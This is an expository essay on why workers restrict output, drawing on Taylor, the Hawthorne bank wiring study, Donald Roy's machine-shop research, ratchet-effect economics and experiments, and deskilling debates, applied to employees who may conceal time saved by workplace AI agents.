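# Output restriction and AI agents at work: how employees' incentives shape use and oversight

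## Why workers hold back output

Workers restrict output when they deliberately produce less than they could, alone or by agreement with fellow workers. The simplest form is working slowly, but workers also hide better methods and run machines below capacity. Engineers, economists and sociologists have written about output restriction since the late nineteenth century, mostly with factories in mind. The question of why workers hold back now also applies to offices that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, usually with the access rights of the employee who runs them.

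Suppose an employee's weekly report used to take her eight hours. She sets up an agent to collect the figures and draft the text, and the report now takes three. If she tells her manager, she may get a bonus, but she may also get five hours of extra work every week or learn that the team needs one person fewer. If she says nothing, she keeps the five hours. Those hours are slack, which is paid time or effort that a worker keeps because the employer does not know how fast the work can be done.

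Trattner (2026) argues in *The question behind AI panic*, a commentary in *Fortune*, that workers may hide what they gain from AI when working faster makes them look replaceable. A worker quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of generative AI and workplace performance, rewrites AI-drafted reports in plainer words and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake, because otherwise "people start expecting certain standards from you". Suh and Oh (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that workers in South Korea take the time AI saves them mainly as leisure on the job, though this does not prove that they are hiding anything.

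The employee's choice also affects deployment monitoring, which tracks what AI systems do in use through logs, automated checks, human approval and incident reports. If her agent gets a figure wrong, she is probably the first to notice, but reporting the error would mean disclosing the agent.

### Taylor on soldiering

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, gave the best-known early account. In *Shop Management* (1911), a handbook he first presented to engineers in 1903, he called slow working "soldiering" and divided it by cause. Natural soldiering comes from the ordinary human tendency to take it easy, which grows stronger when everyone in a gang gets the same daily wage. Taylor timed one energetic labourer who walked to work at three or four miles an hour and slowed to about one on arrival. The man pushed a loaded wheelbarrow quickly, even uphill,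 to be rid of the weight, then walked back slowly with it empty so as not to do more than his lazy neighbour.

Systematic soldiering is calculated, and Taylor thought it by far the worse kind. Workers do it mainly to keep employers from learning how fast the work can go. Employers, Taylor wrote, settle on a maximum that each class of worker ought to earn in a day. Workers soon learn this maximum, and they learn that an employer with proof of a faster pace will find some way to demand it for little or no extra pay. If they are paid a piece rate, meaning a set amount per unit produced, the employer cuts the rate. After two or three such cuts, a worker acquires "a grim determination to have no more cuts". Older men teach this to younger ones and pressure anyone who sets a record, because a record raises one man's wages for a while but leaves everyone after him working harder for the old pay.

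Some of what Taylor saw is hard to explain by laziness. Men held back the output of their machines even when a large increase would have required no extra work. Contractors who hired their own crews refused to adopt better machines and methods mid-contract, because higher profits on the current contract meant a lower price on the next.

Taylor also used a simple calculation to show how a pay scheme can reward workers for hiding how fast they can work. Two men, Smart and Honest, each earn 20 cents an hour and are given a new job that could be done in one hour. Smart takes four hours and Honest takes an hour and a half. The employer makes each man's time his standard and offers him, on top of his hourly pay, a third of the wages saved when he beats it. When both later finish in one hour, Smart gets 40 cents for the job and Honest gets 23⅓ cents. Taylor expected most of the shop to follow Smart's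 example.

*The rise and fall of piecework*, an overview from the labour-economics institute IZA, reports that few workers in advanced economies are still on piece rates. But workers can have reason to hold back output under other pay systems too. Taylor found men on day wages deliberately working slowly because they feared that a fast time would become the basis of a future rate. A salaried employee can similarly fear that working faster will lead to a higher target.

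### Four readings of the same behaviour

Taylor laid most of the blame on management. He argued that employers did not know how long jobs should take, so they guessed, bargained and cut rates, and honest workers became "more or less hypocritical" in response. He proposed timing each operation scientifically, setting a definite task, and permanently paying workers who met it 30 to 100 per cent above the average for their trade. He reported that workers then gladly stopped holding back output. But the evidence for this is largely his own experience, and he made his living by changing how shops were run.

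The human relations school, which grew out of interwar research at Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago, attributed restricted output to the work group. A group develops a shared idea of a proper day's output, and its members ridicule or exclude anyone who goes well past it. Taylor had come across similar pressure on a golf course, where a twelve-year-old caddy told an eager newcomer that going faster meant less money because they were paid by the hour, and that the other boys would give him a licking if he tried it. The group's influence is gentler in *The Fabricated Front*, where the worker makes deliberate mistakes partly because polished reports might make colleagues "think they're not good enough".

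Economists see output restriction as a sensible response to incentives. The worker knows something the employer does not, and expects the employer to use it against her once it comes out. Nobody needs to be lazy or malicious for this to happen, and the remedy is to change what each side can gain or credibly promise.

Labour-process sociologists, who study how employers turn the time they buy into actual work, see output restriction as part of a struggle over control. An employment contract fixes wages and hours but leaves much of the pace and method open, and workers can restrict output to keep a say in both. Some of these writers connect restriction with deskilling, the redesign of work so that skill and judgement move from the worker to management or a machine. They also find evidence in Taylor, who called soldiering "the weapon used by the men in self-defense" and wrote that under his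 own system management had complete control of speed. On this view, better time study lets the employer win the conflict but does not remove its cause.

The accounts overlap a good deal. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) quotes the sociologist Dan Clawson as writing that workers understood it was not in their interest to produce more, which is the economists' point. He also wrote that some had to "pressure and coerce others" to keep quotas in place, which is close to the human relations account. The accounts differ more over what would end the practice. A believable promise to leave targets alone should be enough if the employee with the agent only wants to protect her free hours. It would help less if she is worried about making her colleagues look bad, and less still if she wants to decide for herself how to do the report.

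### The ratchet effect

The economists' name for the central problem is the ratchet effect: workers hold back because high output today leads the employer to raise targets or cut rates tomorrow. A single inequality captures the choice. Suppose that revealing a faster method earns the worker a one-off reward *b* and ends slack that is worth *s* to her in each period. Let δ be her discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which she scales down value for each period she has to wait. It includes the chance that she will still be in the job. Keeping the secret is then worth *s* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + …, which adds up to *s*/(1−δ). She hides the method when

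*s*/(1−δ) > *b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the employee values her five free hours at $10 each, so that *s* is $50 a week, and that δ is 0.99 per week. The secret is then worth 50/0.01, or $5,000, to her, so she would reveal it for a $6,000 bonus but not for a $1,000 one. This does not require unusual patience. Since 0.99 compounded over 52 weeks is about 0.59, she values a dollar's worth of slack a year from now at about 59 cents.

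A bargain could benefit both the worker and her employer, but it is hard to strike. If an hour of her work is worth $30 to the employer, the five hours are worth $150 a week to the employer and only $50 to her. But a manager cannot easily price a method before seeing it, and afterward little prevents the employer from taking the whole gain.

Economists modelled the problem more fully in the 1980s. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled enterprises in planned economies, where planners based future targets partly on current performance, so managers had to weigh a reward now against harder targets later. Lazear (1986), in *Incentive Contracts*, described the same problem for sales staff whose next quota depends on their current sales. They have reason to hide how easily they can sell, although Lazear held that a well-designed contract in a competitive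 labour market can undo the effect. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, considered jobs where the employer can see neither the difficulty of the work nor the worker's effort, and concluded that no pay scheme can prevent output restriction if neither side can commit to its future behaviour.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) shows why the temptation to hold back is so hard to remove. In its model, a regulator pays a firm's costs over two periods and cannot tell whether low costs come from natural efficiency or from effort. A firm that reveals its exact efficiency will face second-period terms that leave it no profit. If it instead imitates a very slightly less efficient firm, its first-period loss is tiny, because it was already at its best level of effort and a small step away from that level barely reduces its profit. Its second-period gain is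 larger, because the regulator now offers terms generous enough for the weaker firm. This applies across the whole range of efficiency, so no first-period scheme can get every type of firm to reveal itself. The paper also mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive.

### What changes the answer

Job mobility affects both sides of the inequality. A worker who expects to leave soon gains less from secrecy. With δ at 0.95, the secret in the example is worth only $1,000. Mobility can also raise the reward for openness, because other employers will bid for someone with a record of fast work. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without competition and almost none with it, whether the market favoured firms or workers.

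A worker's reason to hold back output depends partly on what she is hiding. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers* shows that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece rates possible when workers are hiding their own ability. It contrasts this with the case Gibbons studied, in which they are hiding how hard the job is. An employee who conceals how she uses an AI agent could be hiding either. Her skill at directing agents goes with her to the next employer. But a finished set of instructions that any colleague could run mostly reveals that a report that used to take eight hours no longer does, and rival employers have little reason to pay her more for that.

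The risk of detection makes hiding a method less valuable. If the employer has a chance *p* of discovering it in any week, and the employee gets no reward when that happens, the value of hiding it falls to *s*/(1−δ(1−*p*)). A two per cent weekly chance reduces the $5,000 to about $1,680, and a punishment for concealment would reduce it further. An approved agent may leave logs that show how long the report took, while an agent on a private account may leave the employer no such record. The records used for deployment monitoring can therefore make hiding less worthwhile, but they also give an employee who still wants to hide the method a reason to use a tool that the monitoring doesn't cover.

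A credible promise has the most direct effect. Suppose the manager promises the worker that she can keep the time she saves, and she believes the promise will hold with probability *q*. Her expected loss from revealing the saving falls to a fraction 1−*q* of what it was, so she hides it only when (1−*q*)*s*/(1−δ) > *b*. At *q* = 0.9, a reward of just over $500 is enough for her to reveal it, and if she is certain the promise will hold, any reward is enough. Commitment also removes the ratchet in Laffont and Tirole's model, because a regulator that could bind itself at the start would offer the same terms in both periods, regardless of what it learned in the first.

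Employers have a poor record on such promises. *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, a survey of the field by Gibbons (1996), cites Clawson's conclusion that employers insisted they would never cut a price once they had set it, "yet every employer did cut prices." Cardella and Depew point out that an employer can also get around a promise without technically breaking it, by moving workers to new jobs with new rates or by reclassifying the old jobs. According to Gibbons's survey, if workers will leave after an employer breaks an unwritten promise of a bonus, the employer will keep the promise only while the expected profit per period from the continuing relationship is at least the bonus multiplied by the interest rate. If expected profit falls in a bad year, a promise that once met this condition can stop meeting it.

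Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that firms in a competitive environment will inevitably cut rates and workers will keep good new ideas to themselves, but that firms with some shelter from competition can do better. Their two cases are Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment known for its lasting piece rates, and cotton spinning in nineteenth-century England. *When Piece Rates Work* describes how Lancashire firms and spinners negotiated lists of standard rates that gave workers a share in the gains from new techniques, and how community standards enforced those lists. According to Gibbons's survey, employers posted such rates publicly, and other firms punished those that cut them. This gave the spinners more assurance than a single manager's word, which is all the employee with the agent is likely to get.

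### Paying for one part of a job

Even an employer that keeps its promises may reward the wrong work, a problem the management scholar Steven Kerr named in the title of a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the problem formally, with a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. Higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others, and the loss is worst where the employer cannot measure the other tasks well. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and production workers on piece rates may neglect quality or mistreat shared machines. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when a good measure of output exists and workers would respond strongly to it. In the weekly report example, if the employer rewards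 the number of reports, the employee has reason to spend less time checking the agent's figures, which her manager may never see her do.

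## Output limits in two American factories, and later tests

Output restriction is hard to measure because an employer sees what workers produce but has to guess what they could have produced. Two studies of American factories come closer than most to measuring it. In 1931 and 1932, researchers watched fourteen men wire telephone equipment at Western Electric's Hawthorne works. In 1944 and 1945, Donald Roy, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, ran a drill in a machine shop to pay for his studies and kept a diary of what he and his workmates did. His article "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop" appeared in 1952 and in French in 2000, as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*.

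Both groups held back output and had ways of hiding it. Economists attribute this to fear of higher demands later, but that motive was harder to establish, so they have since tested the explanation with experiments.

### The Bank Wiring Observation Room

Western Electric began its research at Hawthorne in 1924 by studying how lighting affected output, and social scientists from Harvard joined later. Franke and Kaul (1978), in *The Hawthorne Experiments*, trace the bank wiring study to interviews early in 1931, in which employees indicated that informal groups were holding down the pace of work. To observe such a group, the company put fourteen men in a separate room that November. Nine wiremen connected banks of terminals for telephone exchanges, three men soldered the connections, and two inspected them. The researchers observed and interviewed the men but made no deliberate changes to the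 job. The study ended in May 1932, when the work ran out. Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric published the results in *Management and the Worker* (1939), which Kurata (倉田) summarises in detail in *Management and the Worker の概要*.

The men worked under group piecework. Each week the company credited the group with a sum for its finished equipment and shared this out according to each man's hourly rate and hours. If the group earned *E*, a man with an hourly rate of *w* who worked *h* hours received

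*wh* × *E*/*D*,

where *D* is the total of every man's rate multiplied by his hours. The company guaranteed the hourly rates, so nobody received less than *wh*.

A man who worked faster therefore shared the proceeds with everyone else. If all fourteen had the same rate, hours and influence on output, a man who produced 14 per cent more would raise the group's earnings, and his own pay, by 1 per cent. Managers expected the scheme to make the men press slow colleagues to speed up, since a slow man took more from the pool than he put in. The group chief and the section chief, the two lowest grades of supervisor, drew their pay from the pool in the same way.

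The men did put pressure on one another, but they had their own idea of a proper day's work. OpenStax's *Human Relations Movement* puts it at 6,000 to 6,600 connections. This was below the official target, or "bogey", and the men kept to it even though higher output was the only way for the whole group to earn more. Most of the wiremen openly said they could easily do more. The observer saw all of them stop before quitting time, and the men with the highest output generally stopped earliest. The researchers tested the men's skill and knowledge and found no relation between the scores and each man's output.

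The wiremen's actual output varied more than their recorded output, which they kept almost level from week to week in two ways. They reported their own daily totals to the group chief, claiming more than they had done on some days and less on others. They also claimed allowances for time lost to causes outside their control. The observer found that many of these stoppages had been shorter than the men reported, that the men had caused some of them, and that others had never happened. The company left such time out when it calculated a man's hourly output. For example, a wireman who made 6,000 connections in eight hours had a rate of 750 an hour, but claiming an hour's stoppage raised it to 857.

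Kurata describes the rules that went with the limit. A man who worked too hard was a "rate buster" and one who did too little was a "chiseler". A "squealer" told supervisors things that could harm a workmate. The group also expected men with some authority, such as inspectors, not to act superior. The men punished offenders with sarcasm, ridicule and "binging", a blow on the arm. According to OpenStax, they also ostracised those who produced too much.

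One inspector refused to fit in. The wiremen used their claims for lost time against him and loaded him with excessive work to get him transferred. They left another inspector and the group chief alone because both had accepted the group's rules. The group chief knew about the restriction and kept it from the foreman. When the foreman came into the room, the men stopped talking and worked briskly, so he had little chance to find out.

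Roethlisberger and Dickson examined relations among the men in *Interemployee Relations*, a chapter of their book, because the output figures left many questions open. They concluded that the group's rules protected it from rash behaviour by its own members and from outside interference. In their account, resistance to management was one result, though the men had not set out to resist. Company rules that ignored the men's feelings made matters worse. For instance, wiremen liked to help one another and sometimes became less efficient when supervisors refused to allow it.

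### Criticism of the Hawthorne evidence

The Depression is the most obvious difficulty, because by early 1932 the men had good reason to make the work last, and it did run out. The researchers accepted that fear of unemployment was part of the explanation. But their output records, which began before the slump, showed no marked change when it started, and an observer had found much the same behaviour in 1929, when the company was at its busiest. The Depression is therefore unlikely to have created the practice. It may still have strengthened the practice, but the researchers had no comparable group in secure jobs against which to measure the effect.

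Franke and Kaul challenged the Hawthorne studies more broadly by reanalysing the best-known one, in which five women assembled telephone relays in a test room for about five years while researchers varied their rest breaks, hours and pay. The original researchers had credited most of the rise in output to better human relations. Franke and Kaul found that measurable conditions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in output across 23 periods. The most important were the Depression, the quality of the raw materials and what they called managerial discipline, which referred to management's replacement of two of the five women because of their attitude to demands for more work.

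This reanalysis weakens the human relations account that the researchers drew from the studies as a whole, but it does not cover the bank wiring room, so the description of the men's limit stands. It also includes a result that helps to explain the wiremen's behaviour. In a second relay experiment, five workers moved from a pay pool shared with a large group to one shared only among themselves. Their average output rose 12.6 per cent, from 1,634 to 1,840 components an hour, and fell to 1,531 when the large pool was restored, although only the rise was statistically significant. People evidently did respond to pay when they kept more of what their extra effort earned.

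Many people instead know Hawthorne for the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that workers produce more because someone is studying them. The bank wiring room is weak evidence for it. According to *The Hawthorne defect*, a critique of the idea, the men's output did not rise when they moved to the observation room. They appear to have kept to their limit in front of a researcher while hiding it from the foreman, who could act on it.

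Researchers have also disagreed about how well the men understood their situation. Elton Mayo, the Harvard professor most closely associated with the studies, thought workers restricted output because they could not follow management's economic reasoning. Roy doubted this and quoted John Mills, a former telephone engineer, who agreed that Western Electric deserved its reputation for never cutting a piece rate. But Mills added that when a job paid more than the company meant that class of worker to earn, its engineers redesigned the job and set new terms. If the wiremen knew about this practice, they did understand management's reasoning.

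### Quotas and loafing in Roy's machine shop

Roy's shop paid each operator separately, which makes it easier to connect a man's behaviour with his own pay. An operator earned a set price for each piece, or a guaranteed base rate if his piecework earnings came to less. Roy's base rate was 85 cents an hour. Operators called it "making out" when their piecework earnings at least matched the base rate.

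During the war, workers could not easily leave their jobs, and the unions had promised not to strike. Competition between employers for workers can weaken the ratchet effect, but there was less of it for these men than in peacetime. Roy did not tell the managers or his workmates that he was doing research.

Between 9 November 1944 and 30 August 1945 he worked 1,850.5 hours, of which 1,350.9 were on piecework. He sorted the piecework hours by what his output was worth at the set prices:

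| Piecework earnings per hour | Hours |
|---|---|
| 5–14 cents | 3.0 |
| 15–24 cents | 51.0 |
| 25–34 cents | 49.8 |
| 35–44 cents | 150.1 |
| 45–54 cents | 144.5 |
| 55–64 cents | 57.7 |
| 65–74 cents | 63.8 |
| 75–84 cents | 57.7 |
| Unknown, but below 85 cents | 103.9 |
| 85–94 cents | 51.2 |
| 95–104 cents | 19.5 |
| 105–114 cents | 17.9 |
| 115–124 cents | 83.0 |
| 125–134 cents | 496.3 |
| 135–164 cents | 0 |
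| 165–174 cents | 1.5 |

Roy's piecework hours, sorted by earnings, form two humps, one around 45 cents and a much taller one just above $1.25, with almost no hours beyond it. Learning doesn't explain the pattern. Roy made out in 28 per cent of his piecework hours up to the end of February and in 66 per cent from March onward, but both periods have two humps, and the upper one stays in the same place. He also didn't think the company's time-study men had produced one set of easy jobs and another of hard ones, with few in between.

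He explained it by how operators sorted their jobs. Suppose one job would pay $1.00 an hour at ordinary effort and another 95 cents. The operator sees a worthwhile bonus in the first job, pushes himself and reaches $1.25. He decides that the second isn't worth the effort, slows to a pace worth 50 cents an hour and collects the 85-cent base rate. A 5-cent difference between the jobs has become a 75-cent difference in hourly output. Operators called the well-paid jobs "gravy" and the badly paid ones "stinkers", and they restricted output on both, though in different ways.

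On gravy jobs, the operators stopped at a quota of about $1.25 an hour, or $10 for an eight-hour day. Roy learned this before he had run a machine. A personnel clerk had told him that drill operators averaged $1.25, and when he repeated this to Jack Starkey, one of the best operators, Starkey angrily told him that it was the most a man could safely turn in, even if he could make more. Roy said the company would surely have to pay for extra pieces. Starkey answered, "Yes! They'd pay me... once!" (translated back into English from the French text). He predicted that the methods department would be there by the next day to retime the job and halve the price.

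Other men repeated the warning until Roy left. Joe Mucha, who ran the same drill on the day shift, told him to keep below $10.25 a day. When Roy turned in $10.50, Starkey took him aside and said that $1.28 or $1.29 an hour was all right but $1.30 was not. He told Roy about two men who had competed on the same machine until they reached $1.65 an hour. The company then halved the price, and nobody else would take the job. A veteran known as Old Pete said the company had once cut one of his prices from $35 to $19.50 per hundred pieces. Roy heard these stories second-hand and could not check them, but the men behaved as if they were true.

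On stinkers, operators made little effort, a practice Roy called goldbricking. The pay rule is enough to explain much of this. An operator who could reach only 80 cents, which was below the guaranteed base rate, earned the same as one who turned out 20 cents' worth. Even a job that could pay 95 cents offered only 10 cents above the guarantee for an hour of hard work. Al McCann, who reached the quota more often than anyone, once asked Roy how many pieces an hour he would need for $1.20. When he heard it was 18 or 19, he slowed down at once.

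But operators also used slow work to bargain for better prices. Starkey and his partners on the night shift fought for at least nine months over the price of a part called a hinge base, for which the company paid 23 cents. They held output to two or three an hour and asked for 38 cents. In August the company raised the price to 28 cents and then to 31, about a third more than at the start. Here the link between output and later terms helped the men, because they used their low output as evidence that the price was too low.

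### How much output the operators held back

Roy estimated the loss in several ways, using an eight-hour day:

| Work | Basis of the estimate | Hours lost per day | Possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota jobs, March to August | Roy's recorded idle time | 1.39 | 21% |
| Quota jobs, last two months | Roy's recorded idle time | About 2 | 33% |
| Twenty jobs that could beat the quota | Roy's fastest tested speeds | 2.9 | 57% |
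| Hinge bases | McCann's output after he stopped holding back | 3.5 | 78% |
| A gear job before it had a price | Roy's output the next day, with a price | 4.8 | 150% |

The recorded idle time is the most reliable of these figures, because Roy noted when he had finished for the day. It came to 81.9 hours over six months, or about 7 per cent of all the hours he worked, including hours on other kinds of job. It grew as he became more skilled, from less than an hour a day in March to more than two in August.

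Roy's estimate for the twenty jobs is less certain because it assumes that he could have kept up his best speed throughout. On one kind of bracket he made $2.55 in a test hour but averaged $2.04 an hour over a full day. At the lower rate, his estimated loss on that job falls from 57 hours to about 43. Roy thought his estimates were, if anything, too low, because the more skilled men could have found faster methods if they had had a reason to. He considered himself about average among the men on his shift who did similar work, with four better and seven worse, though only three of those seven stayed long enough to belong to the group.

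The gear job shows how much a worker could hide before the company set a price. The company paid the base rate for new work until its time-study men had timed it, and working slowly until then could lead to a better price. Roy followed his workmates' advice and made 64 gears in a day. The next day the job had a price of $7.95 per hundred. He thought he could make about 100 if he pushed himself, but he finished 150 in seven and a half hours.

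McCann similarly underestimated how fast he could make hinge bases, even while he was hiding his capacity from the company. He told Roy that the men could make one in 16 minutes, or 3.75 an hour. When he gave up hope of another increase, he raised his machine's speed setting from 95 to 130 and was soon finishing his day's quota in six hours, at more than five an hour.

McCann also said that standing around all evening had been driving him crazy. Slack was much less enjoyable for a man who had to spend it looking busy than the simple ratchet model assumes. Whether a worker had to look busy depended partly on who was watching. Ed Sokolsky, who shared Starkey's machine on the night shift, said that he could finish ten hours' work in four and spend the rest of the night as he pleased. Starkey had the same work on the day shift, when senior managers were around, and had to stretch it over eight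 hours, so their presence changed how he held back but did not raise his output.

Even a worker at the next machine could misread what he saw. Roy once noticed his neighbour Tony idling and assumed Tony had reached his quota, but Tony was working slowly on a job that the company had not yet timed. Roy concluded that an observer needs information from the worker himself to tell these kinds of restriction apart.

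### The fix

Operators relied on other staff for tools, materials, machine set-ups and inspection. Roy's "Efficiency and the Fix" (1954) describes how tool-crib staff, set-up men and inspectors helped operators get round new rules that management brought in for the shop. The men called this arrangement "the fix". The paper also appears in French in his collection *Un sociologue à l'usine*.

His earlier article has examples of such help. McCann, who was a set-up man for a time, told Roy to run his drill slowly while the company was studying a new job. Another set-up man complained that Roy and his workmates were repairing too many defective parts. The stockroom man passed on news that the methods department planned to cut the price of one of Roy's best jobs. When Sokolsky left early, he got somebody else to clock out for him.

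Operators also evened out their output with a "kitty" of finished pieces saved for another day. One night in March, Roy made 89 pieces, added 40 from his kitty and turned in 129. The Hawthorne wiremen had similarly evened out their output in the figures they reported.

Getting round the rules did not always reduce output. One new rule required an operator to show a work order before he could collect material for his next job. In April Roy finished early and wanted to get ahead, but the rule left him idle for four hours. He thought that many of the rules management introduced to speed up production slowed it down. If he was right, the fix sometimes kept the shop running, but it still left managers with records they couldn't fully trust. The inspectors' part in it is the most troubling, because an inspector, like an employee who approves an AI agent's actions, is supposed to provide an independent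 check.

### Burawoy's different question

In 1974 the sociologist Michael Burawoy went to work in the same company, which had since become part of a larger group, according to the preface to Roy's French text. He found that operators still tried to make out and still observed a limit. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why they worked as hard as they did, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked why workers did not work harder.

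Burawoy answered that making out had become a game. It gave operators a goal to pursue through a long shift, and they judged one another by how well they played. While absorbed in beating the rate, they seldom questioned the system that set it. The company also gave them a stake in staying by offering chances to move to better jobs and a formal grievance procedure. Burawoy, a Marxist, called the result consent, by which he meant that workers helped produce the company's profits because they had some real but limited choices in how they did so.

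This interpretation is hard to test, but some of Roy's notes fit it well. An operator named Dick Smith told him that he liked a well-paid job because he could throw himself into it and enjoy it. Roy's legs ached after an evening of deliberately slow work, although he had done very little. The men also worked fast to reach the quota before they stopped, so an employer that broke up the game to recover the idle hours might lose some of that effort.

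Burawoy's question also draws attention to the standard by which output counts as "restricted". Tom Lupton, who spent six months as a worker in each of two factories in 1955 and 1956, complained that earlier researchers had treated management's goals as sacrosanct, according to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management texts. Roy's hours count as lost when compared with the most he could have produced, but a worker might think the company had paid for no more than he did produce.

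### Experiments on the ratchet effect

The men constantly said that fear of price cuts caused the quotas, but Roy did not claim to have proved it. He pointed out that proof would require an experiment that reduced this fear and measured the effect on output.

Cardella and Depew came close to this in a laboratory at Texas Tech University, where participants did a real task for piece rates over two periods. In one version the rate stayed fixed, which showed how much people could produce when they had no reason to hold back. In another, anyone who produced too much in the first period received a lower rate in the second, and participants held back significantly. The experimenters had told them about the cut in advance, however, so the result shows how people respond to a known threat but not how often employers make one.

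The experimenters then made the cut depend on a whole group's output, and participants hardly held back at all. A person who slowed down gave up her own earnings, while any benefit went to everyone, so each participant could work at full speed and hope that the others would keep the total low. But letting group members talk to one another before they started was enough to bring restriction back. The Hawthorne wiremen had dealt with a similar problem by using nicknames and blows on the arm.

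Participants who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. The employer therefore loses later output as well as the output withheld at the time. The same effect may explain why McCann was so wrong about the hinge bases.

Earlier tests reviewed by Cardella and Depew gave mixed results. Cooper and colleagues (1999) found clear ratchet effects among both students and managers of Chinese firms. In an experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), most participants revealed how productive they were, but the people playing the employer seldom used this to raise quotas, so participants had little to fear from revealing it. Bellemare and Shearer (2015) told workers at a tree-planting firm that low output in a trial period could bring them a higher piece rate. The planters slowed down, much as Starkey and his partners had done over the hinge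 bases. Allen and Lueck (1999) found little sign of a ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers.

### A warehouse where workers barely held back

In the largest test, reported in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) worked with a company whose employees collected customers' orders in a large warehouse. The bonus depended on a worker's speed relative to a target rate. If the target is 100 items an hour, for instance, a worker who collects 110 scores 1.10. If the company then uses her speed to raise the target to 110, the same work scores only 1.00 and her bonus falls.

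The company randomly assigned 1,294 new employees either to a scheme with this ratchet or to one without it. Those with the ratchet worked 0.1 per cent more slowly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even among the workers with the most time to learn, or with the strongest reason to hold back, the reduction was only about 0.5 per cent. Abeler and colleagues calculated that workers who fully understood the scheme would have slowed by at least 5.5 per cent. These employees did respond to money, since effort had risen by 12.5 per cent when the company first added bonuses with fixed targets to its hourly wages.

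A second experiment, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months and gave them more opportunity to learn from one another. The slowdown was still only about 1 per cent.

The researchers suspected that workers had not noticed the ratchet, and tested this online with the same workforce. One group received the complicated warehouse scheme, and another received a version that stated the financial consequences plainly, made the best strategy easier to work out and removed random variation. Workers given the simpler version slowed down much as theory predicts. When asked how best to respond to the incentives, 44 per cent of them mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 19 per cent of those given the complicated scheme. People who scored higher on a short test of whether they think past an obvious answer were more likely to recognise the ratchet. Workers who recognised it online had also slowed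 down more in the warehouse.

Similar online experiments with a different group of workers showed the same pattern, and each of the three complications made people less likely to respond. Fear of dismissal may have kept some warehouse workers from slowing down, but it could not explain the difference between the two online schemes.

Roy's workmates, by contrast, knew the price of every piece in cents and had stories of particular men whose prices had dropped. An experienced operator explained the danger to Roy before he had drilled a hole. The warehouse workers also had colleagues, and ten months to talk to them, but few of them worked out the formula that linked their current speed to their later bonuses.

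Abeler and colleagues also found that, although the confusion led workers to work harder than was in their own interest under the existing scheme, it could also benefit them. A company gets more from each worker who doesn't slow down, and on some assumptions it would then offer terms that left both sides better off than a scheme everyone understood.

### What follows for AI agents

None of these workers had an AI agent, but the results suggest when an employee who has one will keep quiet about the time it saves. If an agent speeds up her weekly report, and a colleague who reported a similar saving last month was promptly given extra work, she can see that the same is likely to happen to her. If the company instead feeds the agent's logs into a formula that gradually raises everyone's targets, she may never make the connection and may go on showing how fast she can work. An employer could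 be tempted to keep such a formula obscure, but the online experiments suggest that employees would start holding back once somebody explained it to them in plain terms.

An employee's colleagues matter most when the employer judges the team as a whole. She can protect a target that depends only on her own speed by saying nothing. If the target depends on the team's total output, her silence achieves little unless the others also hold back, so they need a way to agree on this and to deal with anyone who doesn't comply. People who prepare the same reports and talk every day can do this more easily than freelancers who never meet. The pressure on individuals could be greatest where a manager takes the fastest person's time as the standard for everyone, because the whole team then loses its free hours if one employee shows what her agent can do.

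## Numerical control and the deskilling argument

The operators in Roy's machine shop could hide how fast a job could go because they ran the machines themselves. From the late 1940s, engineers built lathes, mills and other machine tools that followed a program stored on tape. Some managers hoped this would end the operators' quotas, since the tape would set the pace instead of the operator. These machines became the main test case in a long argument over deskilling.

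### Braverman's argument

The best-known version of the argument is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman wrote as a Marxist and had been a coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker before he became a publisher. Like other labour-process writers, he started from the employer's need to control how workers use their paid time, which is hard when the workers know the job better than their managers. He found the employer's solution in Taylor's writings and set it out in three steps.

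Managers begin by gathering workers' knowledge. Taylor spent twenty-six years studying how machinists cut metal. He worked with twelve variables, including the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and the speed of the machine, and ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests to find the best combinations. He put the results on a slide rule, and his machinists had to follow instructions based on it instead of their own judgement.

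Managers then separate conception from execution, so that one group decides how to do a job and another does it. Taylor wanted to move all "brain work" from the shop to a planning department. He argued that a worker who found a quicker method had reason to keep it to himself, so management had to develop the methods. He also expected to save money, because less skilled and therefore cheaper men could run most of the machines once the planning department had taken over the planning.

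Finally, managers use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step of the work. The planning department writes down what each worker must do, how to do it and how long to take, and then records the result. Braverman called this a "paper replica" of production. He thought the practice would spread through offices as well as factories and lower the skill of the working class over several generations. Some workers would rise into planning jobs, but in his view these promotions only hid the general decline.

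This gives workers a reason to hold back even when they can trust their employer not to raise their targets. In Braverman's account, a worker's know-how makes her hard to replace, and she loses bargaining power once the employer can write it down.

### Two ways to program a machine tool

In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble traced the automation of American machine tools after 1945 and compared two ways of programming them.

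In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The tape then drove motors that repeated those movements. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947. It could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Peaslee noted that it also captured small adjustments that a machinist made without thinking. These adjustments are an example of tacit knowledge, which a worker uses but has not written down and may find hard to put into words.

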